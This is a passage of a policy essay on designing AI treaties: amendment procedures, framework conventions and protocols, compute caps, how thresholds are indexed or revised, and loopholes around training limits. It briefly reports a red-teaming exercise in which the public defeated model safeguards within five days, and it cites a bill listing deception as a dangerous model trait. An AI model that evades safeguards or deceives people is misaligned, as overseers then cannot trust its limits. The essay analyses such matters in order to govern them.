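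The rules for measuring compute seem most like an ordinary shipping amendment. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, inspectors would have to convert each new chip into a number of Nvidia H100s. The calculation is technical, every party needs the result, and it involves no payments. But it isn't wholly neutral, because a rate that understated the power of Huawei's chips would let China keep more of them outside monitored sites. An expert panel could settle most disputes by testing the chips.

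An amendment lowering the compute cap is just as simple to write, because it changes one number, but it has a much larger effect on who wins and loses. Suppose ten states belong to the treaty and two of them have companies that train near the limit. The other eight could adopt a lower cap by a two-thirds vote without giving anything up, much as states without whaling fleets voted to end whaling. They might be right about the danger, but states with such companies would be unlikely to join a treaty that allowed this. A rule like the Montreal Protocol's could help, requiring a majority among the states with frontier developers as well as among the rest.

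Drafters might also copy the tonnage test and let states with half of the world's AI compute block a change. That would give the United States a veto, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked. China would not have a veto unless the drafters set the blocking share much lower. In a treaty between the two countries alone, either one's objection would stop an amendment. Tacit acceptance would still keep an agreed change from waiting years for a committee hearing.

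States share an interest in a lower cap, but some would benefit more than others. A discovery that made small training runs dangerous would threaten everyone, as the spread of nerve agents does. In an ordinary year, however, a lower cap would mostly protect the leading developer if its strongest models already existed, or mostly help its rivals if they could catch up below the limit. Governments would consider this when judging each proposal. They would be less likely to suspect an attempt to gain an advantage if the proposal followed a published measure of algorithmic progress.

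Tacit acceptance is a poor way to raise the cap, except up to a ceiling the legislatures have already approved, because a distracted government could let a dangerous increase through by doing nothing. Anything that moves money between countries, such as a training fee or a fund for sharing AI's benefits, should also be in the ratified text from the start. The ozone fund was likewise in ratified text before most of the later adjustments.

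Individual opt-outs would suit definitions and reporting forms better than the cap itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for the cap. Under it, an objection sends the proposal to a full conference, and the result binds everyone. If a major power insisted on an opt-out, the others could penalize its use, as SOLAS does with certificates. For example, they could refuse to sell advanced chips to a state that kept the old limit. This would work only while the states that accepted the new cap controlled the supply of chips.

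The shipping timetable would be too slow for AI. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap loosens 4.3-fold in the sixteen months MARPOL amendments require, about twofold in the eight months of the 2007 ozone adjustment, and by about a third in the whaling convention's 90 days. Shipowners need that time to refit vessels and find new fuels. An AI company can cancel a planned training run much faster, so a treaty could reasonably allow 60 days for objections and 30 more for developers to adjust.

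MARPOL also protects ships that are already on order. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, a change affecting a ship's structure applies only to ships whose owners sign the building contract after it takes effect. If an AI agreement offered the same protection, developers could hurry to finish large runs after a lower cap had passed but before it took effect. To prevent this, the new cap would have to cover runs already in progress, or the parties would have to freeze new runs above it from the day of the vote.

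### Silence and parliamentary consent

Suppose a parliament approves a treaty with a compute cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Four years later the cap is 10²³ FLOP, companies face prosecution for exceeding it, and no legislator has voted on the change. The government never formally accepted the change either. It took effect because the government didn't object before the deadline. The government may have agreed with it, or the two officials who follow the treaty may have been too busy to respond.

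Defenders of tacit acceptance reply that parliament agreed to the procedure when it approved the treaty. Dutch law follows this reasoning and normally requires no new parliamentary approval for annex changes that only carry out an approved treaty, unless parliament reserved the right to approve them when it accepted the treaty. Such advance consent is convincing when legislators can see how far a future change might go, but much weaker when the change is of a kind they did not expect. States that had joined MARPOL to control pollution made this complaint when a global fund was proposed. MARPOL already requires amendments to an annex to relate to that annex's substance, but this did not settle the argument. An AI treaty could do better by listing the figures that may change and the range for each.

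Any state can object to an amendment, but the right to do so normally belongs to its government, and its parliament may have no say. Britain's 21-day wait before Parliament applies to treaties that need ratification, so ministers need not observe it for an amendment that binds Britain unless it objects. The American secretaries of state and health rejected the health amendments without a vote in Congress. Tacit acceptance therefore gives executives more power whether they want a change or not. This will bother people who see legislatures as the source of the treaty's authority, though perhaps not those who see them mainly as a check on reckless withdrawal.

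The objection period could give legislatures a real role if domestic law required the government to send them each amendment at once, with its reasons. They could then tell the government to object before the deadline. New Zealand did something similar in 2023, when an incoming coalition used the health regulations' longer deadline to reject the 2022 amendments so that it could first test them against the national interest. In the United States, Congress could not give one chamber the power to order an objection, because the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in 1983. Congress could guarantee a quick vote on a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and an override would require two-thirds of both houses.

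Legislatures also need time, and a 60-day window that opened in late July could close before many of them returned from their summer break. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, the old cap would loosen by 73% over a six-month window, compared with 20% over 60 days. Applying the amendment provisionally from the day of the vote would avoid much of this loosening, though developers might lose up to six months of large training runs if enough states then objected. For a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe, that is probably a smaller risk than letting the runs go ahead while legislators decide.

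## A framework treaty first, detailed protocols later

Tacit acceptance helps states change a rule only once they have agreed on one. Suppose the United States and China both accept that some AI development is too dangerous but cannot agree on a compute cap. They could begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. They could then add the cap in a protocol.

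### What each stage contains

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, describes what a framework treaty normally includes. The treaty states its objectives and gives the parties broad duties, such as adopting policies that serve those objectives. These duties are vague but binding. The treaty also creates a secretariat and a conference of the parties, which organises the negotiation of protocols.

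A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and usually only parties to the framework may join. A US president who used the treaty route would therefore need a two-thirds Senate vote twice, first for the framework and then for the protocol containing the cap.

Drafters can shorten the wait for protocols by attaching some from the start. The 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons came with three, and a state had to accept at least two to join. The United States accepted two in 1995 but did not accept the one on incendiary weapons until 2009. An AI treaty could make the protocol with the cap compulsory and the others optional. If every protocol is optional, states may end up with different sets of duties.

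### The ozone layer and the climate

On 22 March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a convention on protecting the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The convention committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical, because they disagreed about how to control CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

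Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss. It required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by about 1999. President Reagan sent it to the Senate that December, and senators approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988. The Vienna Convention entered into force in September 1988 and the protocol on 1 January 1989. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 1996. They did so by adjusting the protocol, and such adjustments bind the parties without ratification.

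The climate convention followed the same plan. Governments adopted it in May 1992, and the US Senate consented in October. The convention set developed countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee recorded that any later agreement on targets and timetables would also need the Senate's consent.

In 1995 the parties decided that the first protocol should add no new duties for developing countries. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign such a deal. Governments still adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December. It required developed countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

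Kyoto could take effect only after developed countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36%, so once President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could not bring it into force without Russia. Russia ratified it in November 2004, after the EU backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The Paris Agreement of 2015 took effect within a year, but it let each country choose its own target, and the United States has since left it, rejoined and left again by executive decision.

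Villalobos and Maas point to similar delays under the biodiversity convention, whose protocols cover genetically modified organisms (Cartagena) and the sharing of benefits from genetic resources (Nagoya).

| Later agreement | From framework to adoption of the later agreement | From framework to its entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal (ozone) | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Kyoto (climate) | 5.6 years | 12.8 years |
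| Paris (climate) | 23.6 years | 24.5 years |
| Cartagena (biodiversity) | 7.7 years | 11.3 years |
| Nagoya (biodiversity) | 18.4 years | 22.4 years |

Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals controlled under the Montreal Protocol, while global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012.

Both treaties had two stages, so staging does not explain the difference. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes. The largest, DuPont, came to support international limits partly because it feared that American rules alone would favour its foreign competitors. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and replacing them looked expensive to nearly everyone. The US Senate would not accept cuts that did not apply to China and India,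 so the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified Kyoto.

AI resembles the ozone case in that few companies train frontier models and few make the chips. But a developer that gives up a large training run has no harmless substitute to sell, and its government may fear losing a military lead as well as a market. An AI protocol would probably be harder to agree on than the Montreal Protocol. A frightening accident that left time to negotiate might make agreement easier, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole helped to do for ozone.

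### The case for a framework convention on AI

Villalobos and Maas nevertheless think that a framework convention may be the most practical treaty available for AI. They worry that the United States and its allies will make one agreement about model safety while China leads developing countries into another about sharing AI's benefits. China has since gone ahead with its World AI Cooperation Organization, which makes this split look more likely. A broad framework could cover both subjects and leave the details of each to a protocol. It would also guarantee every member a seat in later negotiations, which matters most to countries that the two leading powers might otherwise ignore.

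They also argue that detailed rules written in a hurry may be bad, and hard to fix because treaties are hard to amend. Waiting would let governments learn more about what AI can do and which safeguards work. But if the treaty's duties are vague, some governments will do only the minimum and call it compliance.

The proposed hybrid treaty would have a wide scope but include specific duties from the start wherever states already agree, and an institution that could check compliance immediately. It would list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance. If governments would not accept full verification, the treaty could create a basic verification system that the conference could develop without a new protocol.

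The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is one example of a hybrid. It regulated shipments in detail and left liability for damage to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later it still had not entered into force. The hard question, which for the United States and China is the compute cap, can thus stay unsettled long after the easier ones have binding rules.

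Agreement on specific bans can also become harder over time. Villalobos and Maas suggest that the first treaty might prohibit highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now sell AI agents that complete tasks that would take a person a week, so a ban worded this way could cover products that millions of people use.

Villalobos and Maas also describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. The convention would aim to share AI's benefits globally, reduce severe global risks, and ensure decisions about AI's future are legitimate and effective. The proposal includes a protocol on global public safety and security risks. Drafting that protocol alongside the framework would save time, though governments would still have to ratify it.

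### The Council of Europe's convention

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. It opened for signature that September.

The Council of Europe treaty (2024) requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks, give people whose rights are affected a way to complain, and set up independent oversight. Each party must report on its work within two years of joining. Each party must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it decides this for itself.

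The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights, so training a giant model would mostly fall outside it. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway and the EU chose the first option, and Ukraine chose the second.

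The preamble says that further instruments may supplement the convention, but the text lists no protocols and sets no timetable. A conference of the parties can discuss additions and amendments. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member governments, must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the United States or Japan joined, it would have no vote in the committee but could block an amendment by doing nothing. A party could leave with only about three months' notice.

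The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl) listed the EU and twenty states as signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. The only ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the convention still needed all three member ratifications more than two years after the signing ceremony.

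The EU could ratify the convention relatively easily because its AI Act already covered much of the subject, and it told the other signatories that it would apply the convention to companies through that law. Even so, ratification took more than eleven months from the proposal, dated 3 June 2025 (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). A protocol with a compute cap would require much more from legislatures than the convention does.

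### Waiting for the first protocol

The main objection to a staged treaty is that AI may become uncontrollable, or dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, before governments agree on the first protocol. Villalobos and Maas doubt that it is safe to begin with broad duties alone, because harm from AI could come sooner than harm from climate change or be harder to repair. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states that need a framework convention are probably already deadlocked, so the protocols will take a long time too.

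Even an outdated cap limits how much compute companies use, whereas a framework without a cap sets no limit. At the rates used earlier for a state outside the agreement, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. On the ozone timetable, it would grow about 500-fold before governments adopted the first protocol and 12,000-fold before the protocol took effect. Shortages of chips, electricity or money might slow this growth, but the fastest precedent in the table would still be far too slow.

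The gap between the framework treaty and its protocols would also change the bargaining, because while governments wait to learn more about the risks, they may learn who would gain from each rule.

### Limits first, conditions for relaxing them later

Finke keeps the two stages but reverses their order. The ozone convention could postpone its limits because damage to the ozone layer built up slowly. Finke argues that limits on AI should bind at once, and that the parties should use the first stage to work out when they can safely relax them.

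During the agreement's five-year term, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could use the two-year extension or let the agreement end. A party could still withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, though Finke would omit this exit if no one outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

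Finke uses four criteria to rate seven ways of deciding when to relax the cap. The first two are accuracy, meaning that the condition for relaxing the cap reflects whether the danger has fallen, and verifiability, meaning that the parties can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two are how much freedom the option leaves each state and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

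| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom of states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
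| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions settled later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by freedom, verifiability and precedent. Finke rates only progress in safety and preparedness as highly accurate, but nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress. A treaty might require that skilled testers be unable to make a model give harmful answers. Finke reports that in one such test, nobody defeated the safeguards on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of attempts. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

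The other options also have problems. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause AI incidents, and a country essential to a global AI project could keep the cap in place by refusing to join. Finke therefore combines later conditions with a time limit and a right to withdraw. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and they omit accuracy for the central part of the recommendation because that part depends on conditions nobody has written.

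Finke's sequence suits AI better than the ozone sequence, because a cap is already in place if the second stage is delayed. But governments would have to agree on the cap before signing anything, a decision that a framework convention lets them postpone.

Two details also need repair. First, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to continue, so a government that wants to race can let it lapse by refusing every proposal. Second, the later conditions cover only raising the cap. With training efficiency tripling each year, a fixed cap would in effect loosen 243-fold over the five years, so the parties would also need a way to lower it during the term.

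The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1972. Their Interim Agreement largely froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. It took effect just over four months after it was signed. When it expired in 1977 without a replacement, both governments said they would keep observing it, and they signed SALT II two years later. The freeze held, but it did not limit warheads. Both sides fitted more warheads to each missile, so the number of launchers came to matter less, as the amount of compute would under a fixed cap.

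### One vote or several

When a legislature approves a framework treaty, other governments learn little about whether it will accept the protocols. The US Senate approved the climate convention, which cost the country almost nothing, within weeks of receiving it. Five years later, it unanimously rejected the basis of the Kyoto deal. If the United States and China ratified a general AI convention, each would still have to guess whether the other's legislature would accept a cap.

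Finke's sequence puts the politically difficult vote first. Legislators would know which cap they were approving, and the five-year term would limit how long it bound them. Congress approved the 1972 freeze this way, by a majority in each house instead of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate could reduce the number of later votes by consenting in advance to protocols within stated limits.

Finke requires the parties to agree on the conditions for relaxing the cap but does not specify whether their legislatures must approve those conditions. There is a good case for a vote, since raising the cap far enough would end the agreement in practice. But the wait in the Senate committee is usually a year or two, so the new organisation would need to finish its proposal by about the end of the third year. If it delivered the proposal at the end of the fifth year, the committee could use up the whole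 two-year extension.

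## Moving AI thresholds by formula or by decision

The parties to Finke's agreement could lower their compute cap during its five-year term in two ways. Automatic indexing changes the cap by a formula written into the agreement, with no new decision. Under body-decided revision, a council, secretariat or regulator chooses each new figure. The drafters must first decide what the number is for, because a cap meant to hold AI capability steady has to fall over time, while a threshold meant to pick out only the largest models has to rise.

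### Two formulas

Suppose the parties want nobody to train a more capable model than the cap allowed on the day they signed. As algorithms improve, the cap must shrink at the same rate:

C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ.

Here C₀ is the first cap, t is the number of years and a is, as before, the yearly gain in training efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP falls to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two.

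Most existing rules have a different aim, which is to put extra duties on a few leading developers and leave everyone else alone. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, the threshold must grow with them:

H(t) = H₀ × gᵗ.

With g = 4, a threshold of 10²⁵ rises to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years. Because algorithms also improve, the rule would then exempt models with up to 144 times the effective compute of the original limit, the same growth as in the earlier example of the state outside the treaty. That is acceptable if the rule is meant to spare small companies paperwork, but not if it is meant to keep dangerous models under inspection.

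The falling cap depends on an accurate value for a. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, the cap should be 10²² after two years, but a formula that assumes efficiency triples each year leaves it 11 times too high. After t years, the cap is off by a factor equal to the ratio of the true rate to the assumed rate, raised to the power t.

| True yearly gain in efficiency | Correct cap after two years | Cap under a formula assuming a = 3 | Time until the error reaches a factor of two |
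|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.3 times too strict | 21 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | Correct | Never |
| 5 times | 4 × 10²² | 2.8 times too loose | 16 months |
| 10 times | 10²² | 11 times too loose | 7 months |

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, so even a careful estimate leaves the correct cap uncertain by a factor of more than eight after two years.

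The parties could write a measurement into the treaty instead of a rate. They might pick a reference model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and have a panel find, each year, the least compute with which anyone can match its test scores. If that figure fell to 2.5 × 10²³, the cap would be cut to a quarter. But the panel would see only the methods that developers disclosed. A government that wanted a looser cap could let its companies keep their best methods secret, and the panel would then underestimate progress. Some improvements also save much more compute in large runs than in small ones, so experts could honestly disagree about which figure to use.

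Indexing a threshold is easier when the data come from someone with no stake in the rule. In 2000 the US Congress required companies to notify the government of most mergers worth more than $50 million and tied that figure to gross national product. By 2025 it had risen to $126.4 million without another vote. Companies planning a merger have little influence over the index, whereas AI developers produce most of the evidence about their own efficiency.

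A US rule issued in January 2025 came close to indexing an AI threshold. It restricted exports of the weights, or internal settings, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models less powerful than the best openly published one. The restricted group would therefore have shrunk as open models improved. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

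A threshold tied to the largest training run would also stop rising if a treaty capped training, because the largest run could no longer grow. The largest run is not always the most important one. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Even a perfectly measured falling cap would eventually become too low to enforce. If a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP were divided by three each year, it would be 4.1 × 10²¹ after five years, which a single chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could reach in about four months. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also requires states to report training runs above 10²² FLOP to an international agency before the runs begin. If only the cap fell, it would drop below this reporting threshold after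 about four years. If both fell at the same rate, states would have to report any run above 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after five years, which one chip could reach in little more than a day. Under the draft, a run counts as approved if the agency neither responds nor extends its review within 30 days, so a large number of reports on small runs could lead to many approvals by default.

### Who can change the current thresholds

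Nobody has yet moved a compute threshold in any of the main AI laws, although the European Commission has had the power to do so since August 2024. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above its 10²⁵ threshold have "high impact capabilities", which triggers extra duties. Article 51, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to amend this figure, and to add benchmarks, as technology changes.

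The procedure is fairly quick. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act, a kind of regulation that changes limited parts of a law. Much as with tacit acceptance, the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power altogether.

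*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a document in the German parliament's lobby register, called for 10²⁶. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The published text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10²⁵ in September 2026.

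The delay probably has more to do with deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold than with the procedure. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a statement that many models now exceed the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The first fact is a reason to raise the threshold, but the second is a reason to lower it. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the change would relieve European companies but could also exempt efficient models as capable as those the law was written for.

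The EU can partly avoid choosing between a formula and a decision because its threshold is only a presumption. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as risky. This suits a law that imposes paperwork and testing. A treaty cap that allowed the same arguments would be less useful, since each government would have to trust the other's judgement about exceptions.

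California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's thresholds, but only the legislature can change them. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the department must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

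New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar figures. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but the statute sets the compute figure, so changing it would ordinarily take a new act of the legislature. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 order told the commerce secretary to update its 10²⁶ threshold regularly, though the threshold had not changed when President Trump revoked the order.

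A Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, falls between these approaches. According to Congress Docket, it defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition by rule, but the existing one would stay unless Congress approved the change.

### Definitions without a number

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a compute threshold with definitions based on what a system can do. It would pause work on advanced AI, defined in the sponsors' summary as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning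 a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

This wording is narrower than an earlier version. Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference between matching people on a broad range of tasks and beating them on most could decide whether a current product is legal.

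The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a characteristic that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists examples, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to modify its own functions, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate AI research. On that reading, the bill would ban products already on sale.

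Supporters of the bill may accept that result, since they think the leading companies have already gone too far. As a model for a treaty, though, the definition has the opposite defect to a fixed compute cap. It gets stricter as AI improves, because more systems fit its wording. Whoever interprets "greatly accelerate" would also in practice set the threshold, and their interpretation could determine whether someone faces up to 20 years in prison. A treaty would need to name that interpreter as carefully as it names the body that changes the cap.

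### How the United States moved its supercomputer thresholds

American export law had a compute threshold long before anyone proposed one for AI. Fast computers help design nuclear weapons and break codes, so the United States restricted their sale abroad. From 1991 officials measured their performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a figure calculated from a machine's specifications rather than by running a program on it. At first, a computer counted as a supercomputer if it reached 195 MTOPS. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994.

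In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. For the third group, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones. Exporters had to work out whether a buyer was military or civilian. That year the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence.

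Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. Officials then had ten days to object and demand a licence application. The president could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a report justifying the new figure and waiting 180 days. The increase could then take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

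| President announces | New notification threshold (MTOPS) | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

Computers overtook every one of these numbers. In the autumn of 1999, while the increase to 6,500 was waiting before Congress, Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded the old limit, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer that the government treated as a weapon. President Clinton had promised to review the thresholds every six months, but the waiting period before Congress was about that long. He announced the replacement for the 6,500 figure less than two weeks after it took effect, and the replacement for the 12,500 figure about as quickly. In October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days. The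 threshold rose 95-fold in the 26 months to March 2002, partly because officials were making up for the years when it had not changed.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised both the thresholds and the unit they were set in, MTOPS. It found in 1998 that the study behind the 1996 thresholds lacked evidence for its conclusions about national security. In December 2000 it called the system ineffective, because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than any single machine the rules restricted. It also judged MTOPS an outdated measure. In 2002 it reported that the president's case for a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS lacked a full assessment of how other countries might use such computers for military purposes.

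The government had raised the MTOPS threshold five times in under three years, but did not replace MTOPS with a new measure until 2006, more than five years after the auditors' report. A body that may adjust only the number in an AI treaty could be stuck with a FLOP threshold after FLOP counts have stopped being a useful measure. Its mandate should therefore also cover the method of measurement.

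The record on speed is more encouraging. Presidents could move the threshold repeatedly without a vote, and Congress still received an explanation and had a chance to stop them. But exporters were losing sales under the old thresholds and pressed for every increase. A falling AI cap would have no such lobby, and the companies with the best data would mostly want the cap to stay where it was.

### Getting around a compute limit

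A series of small training runs is an AI developer's nearest equivalent to a cluster of small computers. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and each post-training run, in which a developer improves an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, then improves it in ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Every run is below its cap, but together they use 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

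To prevent this, the rule could count compute per model rather than per training run, so that each new version's total includes the compute spent on its predecessors. SB 53 does something like this by adding the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original run. The AI Act's preamble also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company could still train several specialist models separately and combine them, so the total would need to include the compute for every component.

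Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a harder case. If the larger model's compute does not count, the new model can gain much of the larger one's capability and still be classed as small. If it does count, a student who trains a tiny model on a chatbot's answers could exceed the cap. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to separate these cases by covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the compute used to distill it cost more than $5 million.

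Responsibility can also be split between companies. In 2025 the EU's AI Office proposed treating a business that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification uses more than a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Pinsent Masons reported that the office knew of no modification that large. That may change, since the developer xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, on its own model Grok 4 at the same scale as the original training.

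A company can under-report its computation even when inspectors know how many chips it has. Suppose ten thousand chips have run for 29 days and reached 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the earlier example. If the company says that the chips were often idle and averaged 2.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second instead of 4 × 10¹⁴, the reported total falls to 6.3 × 10²⁴. Inspectors could instead assume that every chip ran at its full rated speed throughout. This would overstate the true figure, perhaps by two or three times, but it would leave little room for dispute, and the drafters could set the cap higher to allow for the overstatement. MTOPS was also easy to calculate but described real performance badly.

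A training cap also leaves out inference, the compute that a model uses in operation. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce a hundred answers and pick the best. If this lets a developer match a much larger model on some tasks, the cap has failed for those tasks although nobody has broken it. Counting inference towards the cap would not work well, because a popular chatbot uses large amounts of it on harmless questions. The parties could limit how much a single task may use, but inspectors would struggle to observe that. Monitoring large groups of chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, at least covers both training and inference.

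Drafters can also create loopholes by allowing exceptions. Under the website's draft, two-thirds of an executive council may allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A developer could describe a general model as a medical one, and a government could vote for another country's exception in return for support for its own.

With a falling index, developers would also know when the next reduction is due, so each new cap would again have to cover runs already in progress.

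### Combining a formula with a decision

A formula fails when progress departs from the assumed rate, and a deciding body fails when its members disagree or give in to pressure. In the United States, the argument over 10²⁵ began before Congress had adopted any such threshold. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that used it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley".

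If the parties use an index by default and let a council override it, a deadlock no longer loosens the cap. Suppose the cap falls by 24% every quarter, or a factor of three each year, unless the council chooses another figure. A government that wants a looser cap must then win a vote, whereas if a body had to decide each revision, the government that wants a tighter cap would have to win it. For this reason, even a quite inaccurate index could be worth having.

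But politicians may override a formula when its results are painful. In 1997 Congress passed a formula that tied Medicare's payments to doctors to economic growth. From 2003 it overrode the scheduled cuts 17 times, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Each override made the next scheduled cut larger and harder to accept. An AI council that kept suspending reductions would have the same problem, since by the end of the second year it would face a single ninefold cut.

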